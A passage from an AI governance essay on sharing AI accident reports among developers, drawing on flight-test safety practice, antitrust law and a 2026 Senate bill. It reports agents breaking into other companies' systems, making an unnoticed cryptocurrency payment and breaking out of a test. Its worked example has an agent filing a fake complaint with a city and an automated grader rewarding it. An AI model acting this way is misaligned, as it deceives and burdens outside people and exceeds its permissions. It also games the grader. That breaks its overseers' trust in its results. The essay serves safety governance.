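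An AI investigator would need access to models, training records and staff, which companies would be reluctant to give. METR's work inside OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that companies will sometimes agree, but METR, unlike the NTSB, needs their permission. SAFE's 90-day deadline would show whether the company that had the accident made repairs, but not whether other companies did.

### Whether voluntary sharing is fast enough

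A flight test lesson can arrive late and still be useful because an aircraft design stays in use for decades. An AI developer, however, might train a new model before it hears what went wrong with a competitor's last one.

A legal reporting deadline like California's starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it would have done little about the cryptocurrency payment, which OpenAI took more than two months to notice. Better monitoring would have helped more. Deadlines are more useful when a company knows about an accident and says nothing, which no voluntary scheme can prevent.

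Fast reports are also incomplete. Hugging Face published a technical timeline of its break-in six days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another company, Modal. By then Anthropic had found its own break-ins. A short early warning, followed by corrections, would suit AI better than a polished account months later.

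Employees who change jobs also carry lessons with them. Thomas Huff oversaw flight testing at the US Navy's Patuxent River base before joining Gulfstream in 2012, the year after the G650 crash, to help set up its safety management system, according to his introduction at *Safety Management In A Fly by wire world* (Huff). AI staff move between competitors too, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A new colleague can explain why a precaution exists, which a written report often leaves out. But confidentiality agreements restrict what people may repeat, their knowledge of their old employer's models soon goes out of date, and a company cannot plan its safety work around whom it happens to hire.

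### What competition law allows

Under US antitrust law, courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others by their effects. Courts would normally weigh the effects of exchanging accident reports, but they could see an agreement to delay new models as a limit on output, which they treat much more harshly.

Most of the argument in 2026 was about slowing AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Speaking personally, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy,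 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A private lawsuit filed on 18 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of a pact to slow development.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported what a panel of antitrust experts thought of coordinated slowing. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

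None of this shows that exchanging accident reports is illegal, but uncertainty about the law can discourage it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers who hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at competitors. The article comes from people who helped to shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in the outcome. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

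Antitrust concerns may have limited joint testing too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an analysis in Lawfare, told the agencies that antitrust concerns might discourage similar work on unreleased models. But Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

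Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. That statement could not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year. When Just Security's article appeared, the agencies had issued no similar statement for AI.

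Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to fill the gap. It would let companies exchange information about listed AI risks, but not about prices or costs. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and solely for security, and recipients would need internal controls on how their staff use the information. The bill would also protect coordinated delays if the companies notified the Department of Justice first, which makes it more controversial than a bill that covered only information sharing.

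Even this bill might not cover a small accident. One of its listed risks is that an AI system will substantially reduce people's ability to oversee or control it. An agent that breaks out of a test probably fits that description, but one that submits a false form on a public website might not. A cautious lawyer could therefore approve a report on the breakout but withhold one on the false form.

Public reports avoid much of this difficulty. A company that publishes an account of its own accident makes no agreement with anyone, and competitors learn only what the public learns. A closed group would be safer if it kept to a written agenda, did not discuss prices, customers or release dates, and had a lawyer present. It should also let each company decide for itself what to change.

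### One accident in three formats

Suppose a company tests how well an agent can gather public information by asking it to find out how quickly a city responds to housing complaints. The city's website gives no figure, so the agent files a fake complaint and times the reply. The automated grader gives the agent full marks because the answer contains a number. Five weeks later, the city traces the complaint to the company.

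A **hazard record** in the style of the flight test database would be about a page long:

- **Hazard:** The agent submits false information to a real organisation.
- **Causes:** The agent cannot finish the task just by reading; its internet access lets it submit forms; the grader checks the answer but not how the agent got it.
- **Effect:** Public employees waste time or act on false information.
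- **Mitigations:** Test on a copy of the website; block forms unless a person approves them; include tasks with no available answer and reward the agent for admitting it; review the agent's actions as well as its result; stop after xx blocked attempts.

Another team could use this record before its next test, whatever model it had. But the record would leave out the company, the model and the fact that an accident had happened. A reader could not tell a real accident from a worry raised at a planning meeting, and might skip the most expensive precautions.

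In a **workshop talk**, an engineer would describe the accident under her company's name. She could explain why the team had thought the website was harmless, how the grader missed the false complaint, and which repair failed and which one worked. The audience could ask whether the agent had ever done this to a private business. The company's lawyers would probably remove the grader's exact instructions, the number of similar cases and anything about an unreleased model. If the workshop met only once a year, the talk might come almost a year after the accident.

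A **closed council briefing** could take place within days and include the material the lawyers had cut. Members might hear that the agent had filed false forms in 4 of 20,000 runs, all after a particular change in training. They could also get the task to try on their own models, and the part of the agent's record where it decided to file the complaint. The company would leave out its release plans and perhaps the details of the training change, if those would help a competitor build a better agent. Developers outside the council would hear nothing, and without written minutes, an engineer who joined a member company the next year might not hear about it either.

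The company could use all three formats, starting with the briefing and the hazard record and giving the talk once it knew whether the repair had worked. But none of them includes telling the city that the complaint was false. Flight test formats rarely need this step, because the people hurt in a test accident are usually the crew, and their employer already knows. An AI developer would have to add the step and do it before the others.
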